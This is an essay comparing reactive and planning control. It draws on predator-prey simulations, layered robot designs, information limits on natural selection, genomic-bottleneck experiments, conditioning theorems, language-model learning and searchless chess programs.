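In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators in complex naturalistic environments* (2020), Ugurcan Mugan and Malcolm MacIver tested planning under conditions more likely to favor it. Their simulated prey has to cross an area to reach safety while a predator hunts it. A habit-based prey repeats sequences of moves that worked before. A planning prey simulates possible futures, including where the predator might go, and picks the move that leads to the best results. Mugan and MacIver varied how far the animals could see and how much clutter blocked their view and path.

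Planning brought little benefit at the short visual range typical of life under water. By the time the prey saw the predator, the two were so close that the prey had hardly any options left. On land, where animals can see much further, the benefit depended on how cluttered the environment was. In open terrain the prey had nowhere to hide, so planning a better route didn't help much. Dense clutter hid the predator and left few paths to choose from. Planning helped most at intermediate levels of clutter, as in a savanna, where open ground alternates with cover. There the prey could see the predator from a distance and hide behind the next clump of vegetation.

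Mugan and MacIver suggest that the move onto land favoured the evolution of planning. However, their comparison is not a fair test of what reactions can do, because replaying old sequences is a poor way to react. A rule that turned towards cover whenever the predator came into view might have done much better. The simulation measures how much an animal gains by computing a response when it has no good one stored. This gain is largest where situations vary most and the choice of response matters.

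### When thinking is worth the wait

The courier example shows how the conditions interact. Suppose each move takes 10 seconds, and one morning the wall-following robot needs 20 moves where the shortest route has eight. Taking the shortest route saves two minutes of travel, so searching for it is worthwhile if the search takes less time than that. A modern chip needs a tiny fraction of a second, but a computer as slow as the Stanford Cart's might have needed two minutes or more.

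Time pressure can come from a changing environment as well as from a slow computer. If the staff lock and unlock doors all morning, a route can go out of date while the robot is following it. If each of the eight doorways on the route has a 1% chance of being locked by the time the robot arrives, all of them are still open 92% of the time. With a 10% chance, this falls to 43%. The robot can search again whenever it finds a locked door, but the faster the doors change, the less useful the later steps of a plan become. If they change fast enough, only the first move matters, and a reactive system can choose that.

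The consequences of a mistake can favour either reacting or planning. A wrong turn delays the courier by 20 seconds, so a rough rule is good enough. A prey animal that responds correctly 99 times out of 100 has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 encounters if every mistake is fatal, so it would gain a lot from thinking if it had the time. But a correct response that comes too late is also fatal, which is why even animals that can plan rely on reflexes when something lunges at them.

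Computing uses energy and adds parts that can fail. Scheutz (2002), in *Agents with or without Emotions?*, lists limits on time, memory, computing power, reliability and energy as reasons to prefer reactive control. These reasons have weakened since then, at least for machines. A route search that strained a small robot's processor in 2002 is trivial now, so the penalties that early simulations placed on computation are a poor guide to today's robots. They remain more relevant to insects, which need energy to maintain every neuron.

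### Fast and slow control in the same robot

Few robot builders stuck with purely reactive designs. By the late 1990s, a common design combined fast reactive skills, a component that switched those skills on and off in sequence, and a slower planner above both. Joanna Bryson's *Cross Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture* found that four rival schools of design had all been moving towards separate modules, a hierarchy for choosing among actions, and a parallel system that watches the surroundings and can shift attention to something urgent.

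A hierarchy of actions can help even a system that doesn't plan. In *Hierarchy and Sequence vs Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, Bryson used a simulated world with many conflicting goals and rapid changes. Her reactive system, which arranged its actions in a hierarchy, outperformed systems in which all possible actions competed at once. Constantly reconsidering every action can hurt performance, even in a system that only reacts.

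Current robot models divide the work between a slower network and a faster one. The Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind describes one such model in *Gemini Robotics* (2025). A large network in a data centre interprets the camera images and the instruction, and responds in under 160 milliseconds. A smaller network on the robot turns the large network's output into movements. Getting from image to movement takes about a quarter of a second, but each response contains several movements, so the robot can still issue 50 commands per second.

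The team's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) puts another, slower model above this one. The upper model breaks a long job into steps, passes them on in ordinary language and checks whether each has succeeded. If someone asks the robot to sort rubbish according to local rules, the upper model can look up the rules online before the arms start moving. The rules aren't in the camera image, and applying them means following advice that somebody else wrote. Kirsh thought reactions alone couldn't handle either requirement, and the designers gave both to the upper model.

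The robot company Figure has divided control even more finely. *Helix* (2025) describes a humanoid robot in which a vision-language model runs seven to nine times per second and guides a much smaller network that sets the movements of the upper body 200 times per second. *Helix 02* (2026) adds a still faster network underneath, which handles balance and coordination 1,000 times per second. A robot that starts to tip over has to move a foot well before the slowest network produces its next output.

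This stack resembles Allen's in having the fastest layer at the bottom. But Allen's lower layers could run a complete robot by themselves, though its behavior was simple, while Helix's arm-and-hand network depends on a higher layer to select which object to pick up. The stack's upper layers also follow instructions in words, which Allen's didn't. It is less clear whether they deliberate in Sloman's sense. A model that writes "open the drawer, then take out the cup" has described a sequence of future actions, but we can't tell from the text whether it compared that sequence with any other.

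## How much behaviour evolution can install

Natural selection can install a reaction only if the situation that triggers it keeps occurring, whereas engineers can prepare a robot for an emergency that has never happened. Sloman remarks that a purely reactive human would have needed far longer to evolve, "with more varied circumstances". Whether this is right depends on how often a situation must occur before selection can install a response to it.

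### Reactions to rare situations

Suppose flash floods catch a fraction *p* of a species' young and kill those that lack a particular escape reaction. Animals with the reaction then have an average reproductive advantage, *s*, of about *p*. If the reaction saved only half of the animals that used it, the advantage would be half as large.

Luck also affects which animals breed. Biologists call the resulting random changes in the frequency of a gene variant genetic drift. In a population of *N* animals, drift dominates when *Ns* is well below 1, and selection dominates when it is well above 1. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) calculated in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* that selection's influence on which of two variants prevails rises most steeply around *Ns* = 1. In the flood example, *Ns* is the number of animals that the flood catches in each generation. A reaction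 must therefore save about one life per generation across the whole population before selection has much influence on whether it spreads.

A new mutation that starts in one animal eventually spreads to the whole population with a probability of about

(1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−2*Ns*))

For a useless mutation, this probability is 1/*N*. Mutations can also destroy a reaction, and there are usually many more ways to break a mechanism than to build it. Suppose breaking mutations are 1,000 times as common as building ones. If each mutation spreads or disappears before the next one arises, the odds that the population has the reaction at any given time are e^(2*Ns*) to 1,000. The table shows the results for a population with an effective size of 10,000, which Hledík and colleagues assume for humans. Effective size is the size of an idealised population in which drift would be equally strong. The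 formulas apply to organisms with one copy of each gene. Organisms with two copies show the same pattern with different numbers.

| How often the flood catches an animal | *Ns* | Chance of spreading, compared with a useless mutation | Share of the time the population has the reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 life in 1,000 | 10 | 20 times | over 99.9% |
| 1 life in 2,000 | 5 | 10 times | 96% |
| 1 life in 10,000 | 1 | 2.3 times | 0.7% |
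| 1 life in 100,000 | 0.1 | 1.1 times | 0.12% |
| Never | 0 | equal | 0.10% |

More time does not help with the situations in the lower rows, because the population loses these reactions as often as it gains them. A larger population helps only up to a point. If mutations break the reaction in one birth in 100,000, selection can preserve it only if the flood kills more than one unprotected animal in 100,000, however large the population is.

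How often a danger recurs also matters. If a flood struck every animal at once, but only every 100,000 generations, a population of 10,000 with the same mutation rate would more likely than not have lost the reaction by the time the flood returned.

More varied circumstances make the problem worse if each situation needs its own reaction. An animal has a limited number of encounters in its life, so the more kinds of encounter there are, the rarer each kind becomes. In a population of 10,000 courier robots that could reproduce and mutate, with each seeing 10,000 boards in its working life, each of the 1.1 trillion possible boards would turn up about once in 11,000 generations. Even if a wrong move were fatal, *Ns* would be about 0.00009, so selection could never fill in the courier's list one entry at a time, however long it continued.

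### Bits per generation

Motoo Kimura's 1961 paper *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* estimated how much genetic information selection has installed in animals. It measured this information by how unlikely a result would be without selection. If one animal in 1,024 carries a gene variant and selection spreads it to all of them, the population gains 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. As the variant spreads, animals with the older one leave fewer offspring, and Kimura showed that the rate of gain is proportional to this loss. His typical value for the loss gives about 0.29 bits per generation, and he estimated that animals had accumulated about 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began.

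Robert Worden derived a similar limit in 1995 from the number of offspring. If each pair has *n* offspring and two survive to breed, selection can add at most about log₂(*n*/2) bits per generation, which is one bit for four offspring and two bits for eight. Worden counts only information that appears in an animal's body or behaviour, so a species gains one bit if half its members have blue eyes and selection leaves only the blue-eyed ones. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) defends the limit and applies it to brains. Animals with brains have gone through perhaps 100 million generations. If brain design gained a tenth of a bit in each, the total would be 10 million bits, or little more than a megabyte.

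Worden also works through the evolution of a single complex trait, such as a new way of evading predators. He supposes that it takes 40 bits to specify and makes animals 20% fitter. The chance of getting all 40 bits right by luck is about one in a trillion, so the trait has to evolve in steps. Ten steps of four bits, each giving an advantage of 2%, would take about 1,300 generations, or 0.03 bits per generation. This estimate leaves out the wait for the right mutations and assumes that every step is useful by itself.

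In 1999, David MacKay found that sexual reproduction can let a population gain information much faster than Kimura and Worden would expect. In his model, each of *G* positions in the genome is either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and then the less fit half dies. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains at most about one bit per generation, which matches Kimura and Worden. With sexual reproduction it can gain about √*G* bits, because shuffling the parents' genes restores the variation that selection uses up. For a genome of 10⁸ bits, that is about 10,000 bits per generation.

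Worden calls the assumption that fitness simply adds up unrealistic. He points out that an enzyme or a brain circuit works only if many parts fit together, so fitness is at least a product of the parts' contributions. His objection holds where one wrong part ruins the whole, but multiplication alone doesn't undermine MacKay's result. MacKay's model depends only on which half of the animals is fitter, and a product of many small factors ranks them in the same order as a sum.

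*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) describes two extreme cases that show how much interactions between positions in the genome could matter. Both start from a random genome with 5 million positions. If the positions don't interact, selection eventually finds the best possible genome by changing about three-quarters of them. If every position affects the value of every other, evolution gets stuck after about 17 beneficial mutations, because any further single change makes the organism worse. Real genomes lie somewhere between these extremes.

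Hledík and colleagues explain why the early limits were so low. They prove that the gain in information per generation is at most *kNC*, where *N* is the population size, *C* measures how much fitness varies within the population, and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. This limit can be about *N* times as high as the early ones, but only if selection on each gene is weak. Strong selection is wasteful because much of it goes into making a variant spread quickly, and only the final outcome counts as information. With weak selection, a population of 10,000 and modest variation in fitness, the formula would allow 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a tenth of the human genome's capacity could fill in a million generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened, since some selection was probably strong and changing conditions would have undone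 earlier gains.

This result doesn't extend to reactions to rare situations. In one simulation, 1,000 genes under weak selection (*Ns* = 0.4 for each) together stored 88 bits about a single trait. Such a trait matters in most lives, so the genes share a large total benefit, but a reaction that helps in one life in a million provides almost no benefit to share.

Estimates of this kind are uncertain. The Alignment Forum summary *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution* reports that a computer simulation contradicted Eliezer Yudkowsky's attempt to show that the human genome contains at most 25 megabytes of information. But even a very generous estimate allows too little information for a look-up table. At 40 bits per reaction, Worden's 10 million bits would hold 250,000 reactions and Kimura's 100 million bits would hold 2.5 million. The entire human genome, at two bits for each of its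 three billion base pairs, would hold 150 million, far fewer than the courier's possible boards.

### A genome much smaller than the brain

The genome is also too small to list the brain's connections. *Lost in translation* compares its roughly 6 × 10⁹ bits with a conservative 10¹⁴ bits for the brain, at one bit per synapse. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that listing the connections in the cortex alone would take at least 10¹⁵ bits. The worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has only 302 neurons. A table of which ones connect would take about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold 200 million.

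Anthony Zador, one of Shuvaev's co-authors, called this mismatch the genomic bottleneck in 2019. Human genes must specify general rules for wiring a brain, because they cannot hold enough information to specify every connection. Yet animals are born with specific abilities. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the examples of mice that respond to looming shapes and newly hatched turtles that head for the sea.

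Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much ability can pass through such a bottleneck. They used a small neural network as the "genome" of a much larger one. The small network takes the labels of two neurons in the large network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers repeatedly trained the large network on a task, fitted the small network to its connections, and rebuilt the large network from the small one. They then measured how well the rebuilt network performed before any further training.

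| Task | Compression | Performance at "birth" | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% after full training |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% after full training |
| Recognising objects in colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% after full training |
| Playing the video game BeamRider | about 3,500-fold | almost as good as after training | 3.3 million uncompressed parameters |
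| Making a simulated cheetah run | 4.9-fold | close to its final level | unable to move forward without training |

Shuffling the connections of the digit network reduced its accuracy to the 10% expected from guessing. The small network had therefore captured the arrangement of the connections as well as the range of their strengths.

BeamRider is the most relevant case for Sloman's claim because the network responds directly to what is on the screen. Even if each of the screen's 80 × 80 pixels were only black or white, a table of all possible screens would have more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰ lines. At the highest compression, a "genome" of about 900 numbers was enough to produce a good player.

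Compression sometimes improved behaviour. Uncompressed cheetahs often learned to tumble or slide along on their backs, while the compressed ones ran normally and adapted faster to stronger gravity. But a "genome" for recognising digits made learning to recognise clothes slightly slower.

The experiments prove that compact wiring rules for these tasks exist, but not that evolution could find them, because the researchers adjusted both networks with gradients, which indicate how to change each number to reduce the error. They also passed what the large network had learned back into its "genome", which animals can't do. But an evolutionary search has produced innate abilities in simpler networks. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) reports that Stöckl, Lang and Maass evolved only the probabilities of connections between types of neuron, and obtained networks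 that could compute and control movement without learning.

A wiring rule can stay compact as the task gets harder. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s is odd in the last two digits, the last three, the last four and so on. Each additional digit required another copy of the same module, and a small generator network produced the connections between modules. As the number of digits grew, the generator specified steadily more connections but stayed nearly the same size.

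### Which rules can evolve

In "Evolvability" (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which rules natural selection could find with realistic populations in a realistic time. An organism in his model senses *n* yes-or-no facts and either acts or doesn't. Each combination of facts has one best choice. A rule scores 1 when it gives the best choice and −1 otherwise, and its performance is its average score across situations, weighted by how often each occurs.

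In every generation, the current rule produces a limited number of mutants, and each faces a limited number of situations. If some mutants do noticeably better than the current rule, one of them replaces it. If none does, the next rule performs about equally well. A class of rules is evolvable if this process gets as close as one likes to a perfect score, whichever rule in the class is ideal. The numbers of mutants, situations and generations may grow only polynomially with *n* and with the precision required.

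Valiant proved that simple "and" rules, such as "freeze if there is a shadow overhead and the grass is tall", are evolvable when all combinations of facts are equally likely. Mutations can add a fact to the rule, drop one or swap one for another. As long as the rule is poor, at least one of these changes improves it measurably.

Other short rules cannot evolve in this way. Suppose the best choice is to act when an odd number of facts in a particular set are true. If all combinations are equally likely, a rule that uses the wrong set is right exactly half the time, even if the set is wrong by only one fact. Selection therefore cannot favour rules that are nearly right. With 40 facts there are 1.1 trillion possible sets, and all but the right one do no better than chance. Valiant proved the general result by showing that every evolvable class of rules can be learned from statistics about the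 examples, without access to individual examples. Michael Kearns had already proved that odd-or-even rules cannot be learned that way.

Hamidi and colleagues' network did learn to tell odd from even, but under easier conditions. The relevant digits were always the most recent ones, and the researchers trained the network on two digits before moving on to three. It therefore had useful intermediate steps, like the ten stages in Worden's example.

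An animal that could remember individual examples could work out an odd-or-even rule during its life. Each example gives an equation about which facts the rule counts, and about 50 examples are usually enough to identify them among 40 candidates. Evolution might therefore install a way to learn a rule that it could not install directly. The animal could solve the equations by a fixed procedure, without imagining and comparing courses of action.

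Valiant's score is an average, so a rule can get a nearly perfect score while being wrong in every rare situation. Even an evolvable rule may therefore not achieve what Sloman's claim seems to require, which is a match in every counterfactual situation.

### General reactions

Natural selection can install a reaction to rare situations if the same reaction works in many of them. A mouse that runs from any dark shape growing quickly overhead will escape most hawks, even though no two approach at exactly the same angle, speed and distance in the same light. If 10,000 kinds of attack each occur in one life in a million, a reaction to only one of them gives almost no advantage, but a reaction that works for all of them helps in one life in 100, far above the threshold for a population of 10,000.

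Termite mounds, which Sloman attributes to reactions alone, show how much a few general reactions can achieve. Some are several metres high, although no worker is likely to have a plan of the mound. In 1959 the zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé suggested that termites coordinate their work through the growing structure. A termite that finds a freshly placed pellet of soil is more likely to drop its own there, so small heaps grow into pillars, and neighbouring pillars lean together to form arches. Grassé thought a scent in the soil triggered the reaction. Later experiments have cast doubt on this and suggest that workers respond to the curvature and moisture of the surface.

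On either account, the mound stores the results of earlier work, much as Brooks's robots used the world as their model. The termites' genes don't have to specify where each of millions of pellets should go. If the wind knocks down part of a wall, the damage changes the surfaces that workers encounter, and the same reactions begin to repair it. So termites may need far fewer reactions to build a mound than you would expect from looking at it.

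Termites can build mounds by reacting alone because a heap of soil is useful long before it becomes a mound, and a misplaced pellet does little harm. In 2014 Justin Werfel, Kirstin Petersen and Radhika Nagpal built robots that use local rules to construct a particular building chosen by a person. The robots only react, but a program had to do the planning beforehand, working out rules that would produce that building without trapping any robots.

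### Searching with the help of learning

Learning can also help evolution find an inborn ability. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated this in "How Learning Can Guide Evolution" (1987). They imagined an animal with 20 connections, each either on or off. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations was useful, and being close to it brought no benefit. Without learning, a population of 1,000 would produce an animal with the right combination about once in a thousand generations. That animal's offspring would usually lose the combination, because they would inherit half their genes from the other parent.

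Hinton and Nowlan let genes leave a connection undecided. At the start, each gene had a 25% chance of specifying "on", a 25% chance of "off" and a 50% chance of "undecided". Each animal then tried up to 1,000 random settings of its undecided connections, stopping if it found the right combination. The sooner it succeeded, the more offspring it had, up to 20 times as many as an animal that failed.

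In the first generation, about one animal in 1,800 was expected to succeed. Animals with more of the correct settings in their genes had fewer left to guess, so they succeeded sooner and had more offspring. Correct genes spread quickly, even though the animals never passed on what they had learned. Many connections remained undecided, because an animal with only a few left to guess could find the right settings almost at once.

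Learning turned an all-or-nothing problem into one where partial solutions gave an advantage. Without learning, the population would have faced the same obstacle as in Valiant's odd-or-even problem. However, the model assumes that an animal recognises the right combination when it finds it, and that the same combination stays right for many generations. It also has only 20 connections. With 40, chance would hardly ever produce an animal close enough to the right combination to find it in 1,000 trials.

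### A planner for rare predicaments

Rare situations can together favour planning, just as they can favour a general reaction. Suppose that a million different predicaments each occur in one life in ten million. In a population of 10,000, *Ns* for a reaction specific to one of them would be at most 0.001. A single planning mechanism that could save the animal in all of them would help in one life in ten, so its *Ns* would be about 1,000, minus the disadvantage of a larger brain. Selection could then favour an ability to handle situations that no ancestor had survived, if the ancestors had often survived other unfamiliar situations by planning.

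This gives Sloman a better argument than a shortage of time, because even unlimited time would not let selection install separate reactions to very rare situations. But a broad reaction or a learning mechanism can also combine the benefits of handling many rare situations. The estimates of evolutionary information limit only how much design selection can install, so they can't settle whether human predicaments have enough in common for one such reaction or mechanism to handle many of them.

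The same limits apply to the evolution of planning. Worden argues that evolution can have added at most a few percent to the human brain's design over the last two million years, when the brain expanded rapidly. If so, the differences between human planning and that of other primates required little new genetic information, and probably came mostly from larger versions of existing circuits and what those circuits could learn.

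## How much behaviour training can install

A trainer can correct an individual the first time it makes a mistake, whereas natural selection can act on a mistake only if it kills at least about one individual per generation. Training can therefore install reactions to situations that are too rare for evolution to act on. When Sloman mentioned training as a source of reactions in 2004, psychologists and linguists had been arguing for decades about how much behaviour it could produce.

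### Conditioning a finite-state machine

Until the 1950s, most American psychologists explained learning by conditioning, in which reinforcement such as food connects a stimulus to a response. In a 1959 review, the linguist Noam Chomsky attacked applying this account to language, and many of his colleagues concluded that no theory of this kind could explain how people learn to speak. Suppes (1969), in *Stimulus-Response Theory of Finite Automata*, replied with a theorem about finite-state machines that can reach all their other states from their starting state. For any such machine, some conditioning process will, in the limit, turn a learner with no connections into an exact copy of it.

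His simplest example is a rat in a maze with a black or white card at every junction. Black means "turn the same way as last time" and white means "turn the other way". The correct turn depends on both the card and the previous turn, so the rat has to connect a response to each of the four combinations. A rat that has learned all four can run a maze of any length.

The learner's last response stands for the machine's current state. If the machine has *p* states and *m* inputs, the learner needs *mp* connections, one for each pair of response and input, plus one for a signal that starts the run. On every trial, the trainer presents an input and reinforces the response that the machine would have given. An unconnected pair then becomes connected with some fixed probability, and correct connections never disappear. While a pair remains unconnected, the trainer's inputs and the learner's guesses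 may soon lead to it, and the learner may then connect it. Suppes proves that the chance of this never drops below a certain positive value, so the learner eventually connects every pair with probability 1.

Suppes applied the theorem to plans as well. George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram had argued in 1960 that conditioning could not account for planned behaviour. They described a plan as a hierarchy of units that test a condition, act, and test again until the condition holds. Suppes pointed out that a finite-state machine can represent any such hierarchy, so conditioning can produce it. But a system that runs such a hierarchy is carrying out a plan it already has. Sloman's deliberative systems also construct and compare plans, which the theorem doesn't cover.

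The computer scientist Michael Arbib objected that a learner would never have time to form so many connections. His example was a hierarchy of eight components with four states each, which has 4⁸, or 65,536, combined states. In a final reply, Arbib wrote that he was "charmed" to see stimulus-response theorists accept an exponential number of conditioning states just to avoid assuming a few internal ones.

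That remark mistakenly counts the stages that learning could pass through, rather than the connections it must form. The number of stages is exponential because any set of pairs might be connected at a given moment. The rat's task has 64 such stages but requires only five connections. In his reply, *Stimulus-Response Theory of Automata and TOTE Hierarchies* (1969), Suppes compares this to tossing a coin 100 times, which anyone can do although there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes.

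The number of connections is a more serious problem, as Suppes admitted. With ten possible inputs, Arbib's hierarchy needs 655,361 connections. If all pairs came up equally often and one exposure to each were enough, a learner would need about nine million trials, or 106 days at one per second. That is a lot of training, but not impossible. But a hierarchy with 20 such components has 4²⁰ states, exactly the number of boards the courier could face in the 25-room building.

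Suppes expected real tasks to need far fewer states than his critics assumed. To add two numbers column by column, a child only has to remember whether there is a carry, so a machine with two states is enough. It needs a connection for each of the 100 pairs of digits in each state, 200 in all, and can then add numbers of any length. A table of the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would have nearly 10²⁰ lines. Suppes accused his critics of offering "negative dogma" instead of proof that any well-understood task needs a large machine, but conceded that his own expectation was a conjecture.

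The two-state machine shows how much a good breakdown of a task can save, but in the 1969 theorem the trainer supplies the breakdown, and has to know the whole machine and signal the right response at every step. The learner's responses must also reveal its internal state. Suppes, in *From Behaviorism to Neobehaviorism*, later called this requirement the theorem's "central limitation". Teachers get around it by having beginners say the carry aloud and correcting it when it is wrong. Similarly, when Phoebe Diebold and Ebbey Ebbesen trained two pigeons to act as two-state machines, they displayed a cue for the previous response so that the birds didn't have to remember it. The pigeons made errors on well under 1% of several hundred responses in a row.

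*Learning Theory for Probabilistic Automata and Register Machines* describes a stronger theorem, in which a learner that is told only whether its answers are right or wrong can still learn, in the limit, to sort inputs as any given finite-state machine would. But because the theorem is about the limit, it puts no bound on the time required, which was Arbib's concern.

### A billion parameters in a childhood

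The best-known argument about time is older than the theorem and comes from Miller and Chomsky (1963). *Finitary Models of Language Users* considers a speaker who chooses each word with a probability that depends only on the previous *k* words. In one of its examples, an ordinary English sentence, the second word, "people", requires the seventeenth to be "are" rather than "is", so *k* has to be at least 15. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10⁴⁵ sequences of 15 words, and the speaker needs to know what can follow each of them.

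Miller and Chomsky then made the task easier by supposing that a child learns sequences of grammatical categories instead of words, and that on average only four categories can come next. That still leaves 4¹⁵, or about a billion, parameters to learn. They allowed 10⁸ seconds for childhood, a little over three years, so the child would have to learn ten parameters every second. They thought nobody could seriously propose that a child learns this fast.

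Large language models learn to predict the next word from the words before it, which at first seems to be what Miller and Chomsky ruled out. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, kept verbs in agreement with their subjects over long distances. It could use the previous 2,048 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of about 50,000. A table with a line for every context of that length would have more than 10⁹⁶⁰⁰ lines, whereas GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters.

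GPT-3 could work with so few parameters because none of them is the probability of a particular sequence. Each one affects the model's predictions in a vast number of contexts, and each training example slightly adjusts a large share of the parameters. A sentence about dogs can therefore improve predictions about wolves. The number of parameters in such a model is a poor guide to how long it takes to learn. Miller and Chomsky's calculation is still a good argument against a learner that stores each sequence separately, but it doesn't rule out all learners that predict words from their context.

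Language models have not shown that children learn this way. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, and a child who heard ten million words a year would need more than 20,000 years to hear as much. The BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, allows a fairer comparison by limiting training data to 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by early adolescence. The best entries choose a grammatical sentence over a slightly altered, ungrammatical version more than 80% of the time. So a learner can pick up much of English grammar from about as much language as a child hears, although these models may go over the same text many times.

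Language models also haven't shown that a learner can do without assumptions. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011) start from the premise that any learner needs some bias to generalise beyond what it has heard. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front, not the first. Linguists had often argued that children must be born knowing that such rules depend on phrases and not on word order. Perfors and her colleagues found that an ideal statistical learner could infer this from speech addressed to children, if it could represent both kinds of grammar and preferred simpler ones. The assumptions a learner needs therefore don't have to be specific to language.

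### Eighty billion years of mornings

How long the courier robot takes to learn depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose it starts with an empty list and learns the right first move for a board only when that board comes up, and each of the *N* = 1.1 × 10¹² boards is equally likely every morning. At first nearly every board is new, but repeats become more common, and the last missing boards take the longest to appear. To see all *N* boards, the robot needs about *N*(ln *N* + 0.58) mornings on average, which is 3 × 10¹³ days, or more than 80 billion years, about six times the age of the universe.

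Generating experience faster helps only in small buildings. A simulator that produced a billion random boards per second would get through all the boards for the 25-room building in under nine hours, but it would need about 6 × 10³⁹ years for the 10 × 10 building.

A robot that generalises can stop much earlier. Suppose it considers *H* candidate rules, one of which is correct, and discards every rule that gets a board wrong. A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of boards survives *m* random boards with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−ε*m*). The probability that any such bad rule survives is therefore less than *H*e^(−ε*m*). To push this below δ, the robot needs no more than

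*m* = (ln *H* + ln(1/δ)) / ε

boards. The number of rules enters only through its logarithm.

Suppose the robot assumes that a circuit of at most 3,900 gates can make each yes-or-no decision, such as whether to go north first. This is about the size of the circuit that marks rooms outwards from the office. There are at most about 2 to the power of 109,000 such circuits. To be 99.9% sure of a rule that is right on at least 99% of boards, the robot needs about 7.5 million boards. At one a day that would still take 20,000 years, but the simulator could supply them in less than a hundredth of a second. The 10 × 10 building requires a circuit of about 72,000 gates and 180 million boards, which is 24 times as many boards, whereas learning case by case would take 6 × 10⁴² times as long.

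The whole saving comes from assuming that a small circuit is enough. If the robot considered every possible rule, *H* would be 2 to the power of 1.1 × 10¹², and the formula would require 7.6 × 10¹³ boards, more than the robot would need to see every board at least once. After 10,000 boards, whatever move you chose for a new board, some rule would prescribe it and still fit everything the robot had seen.

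A false assumption can be worse than none. A robot that assumed only nearby doors mattered would learn quickly but keep walking into dead ends further on. An assumption that fits the task closely can help more than the formula suggests. In 2022, Arpit Bansal and colleagues reported training a network to solve mazes nine squares wide by applying the same few layers repeatedly. With more repetitions, it also solved mazes 59 squares wide. Repeating a local step suits mazes because whether a square lies on a route depends on its neighbours in the same way everywhere.

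The formula gives the number of examples needed, but not the computation needed to find a surviving rule among 2^(109,000) candidates, and no fast method for finding one is known. Gradient-based training often finds a good rule anyway, but it isn't guaranteed to. The 99% accuracy is also an average over boards, so all the errors could fall on a kind of board that rarely appears, as in Valiant's model of evolution.

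### Chess without search

Amortised planning means training a policy to output at once what a search would have found. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how far this can go in chess. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning for every legal move in every position, searching for 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion assessed moves from 530 million positions, the equivalent of 24 years of continuous search.

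Their largest transformer, with 270 million parameters in 16 layers, learned to predict Stockfish's estimate for a position and move. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and chooses the move with the highest estimate. It never generates the opponent's replies, so in Sloman's terms it is at most proto-deliberative.

The researchers also trained networks to name the best move directly, without comparing moves. With nine million parameters, a network of this kind solved 66% of a set of chess puzzles, while one that rates each move solved 83%. Most of the difference seems to come from the amount of training data, because each position provides one best move but about 30 moves to rate.

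The large network reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues also compared it with other programs, including AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, whose networks learn by playing against themselves. The ratings in the table come from a tournament among the programs and are not comparable with the Lichess rating.

| Program | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
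|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, value network only | no | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | no | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | no | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations per move | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations per move | 2,858 | 99.6% |

The network could not have looked up its answers to the puzzles, since only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data. At four bytes per parameter, it takes up about a gigabyte, far less than the seven-piece endgame table, and it plays well with all 32 pieces on the board. Unlike the table, which is never wrong, the network makes mistakes. It is rated 412 Elo points below Stockfish, the engine it was trained to imitate, and would score only about one point in every twelve games against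 it.

The network's Lichess rating was 2,299 against other programs, much lower than its rating against people. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons. People often resign when they are losing, so the network doesn't have to finish the game. Programs may also punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. And few people on Lichess play against programs, which makes the two sets of ratings hard to compare.

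Some of its failures come from having no memory. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network's only input is the current position, so it can't detect repetitions. It can also fail to finish off a winning position. In one game, a smaller version of the network could have forced checkmate in three moves but played a move that led to checkmate in five. Both moves were in the top category for winning chances, so its ratings didn't favour the faster one. It might switch to another winning line on the next turn, and if it keeps switching, it may never finish the game.

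To deal with this, the researchers added a rule. When the five best moves all have a predicted winning chance above 99%, the program uses Stockfish to confirm this and plays Stockfish's choice. The "searchless" player therefore uses a little search in just those positions where it needs to follow a plan.

Search had an even larger role in training. The network's skill comes from the 24 years of search that produced its examples, just as the look-up courier's list comes from running the searching courier on every board. AlphaZero and Leela learn from games in which a tree search chose the moves, so their networks' strength also comes from search done before the game, even when they play without it.

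Search during training is not always necessary. DeepMind's DeepNash, presented in 2022, learned the board game Stratego without searching ahead in training or in play. It learned by trial and error instead, playing an enormous number of games against itself. Players can't see what their opponent's pieces are in Stratego, which makes search unusually difficult. DeepNash ranked among the top three players on the largest online Stratego platform.

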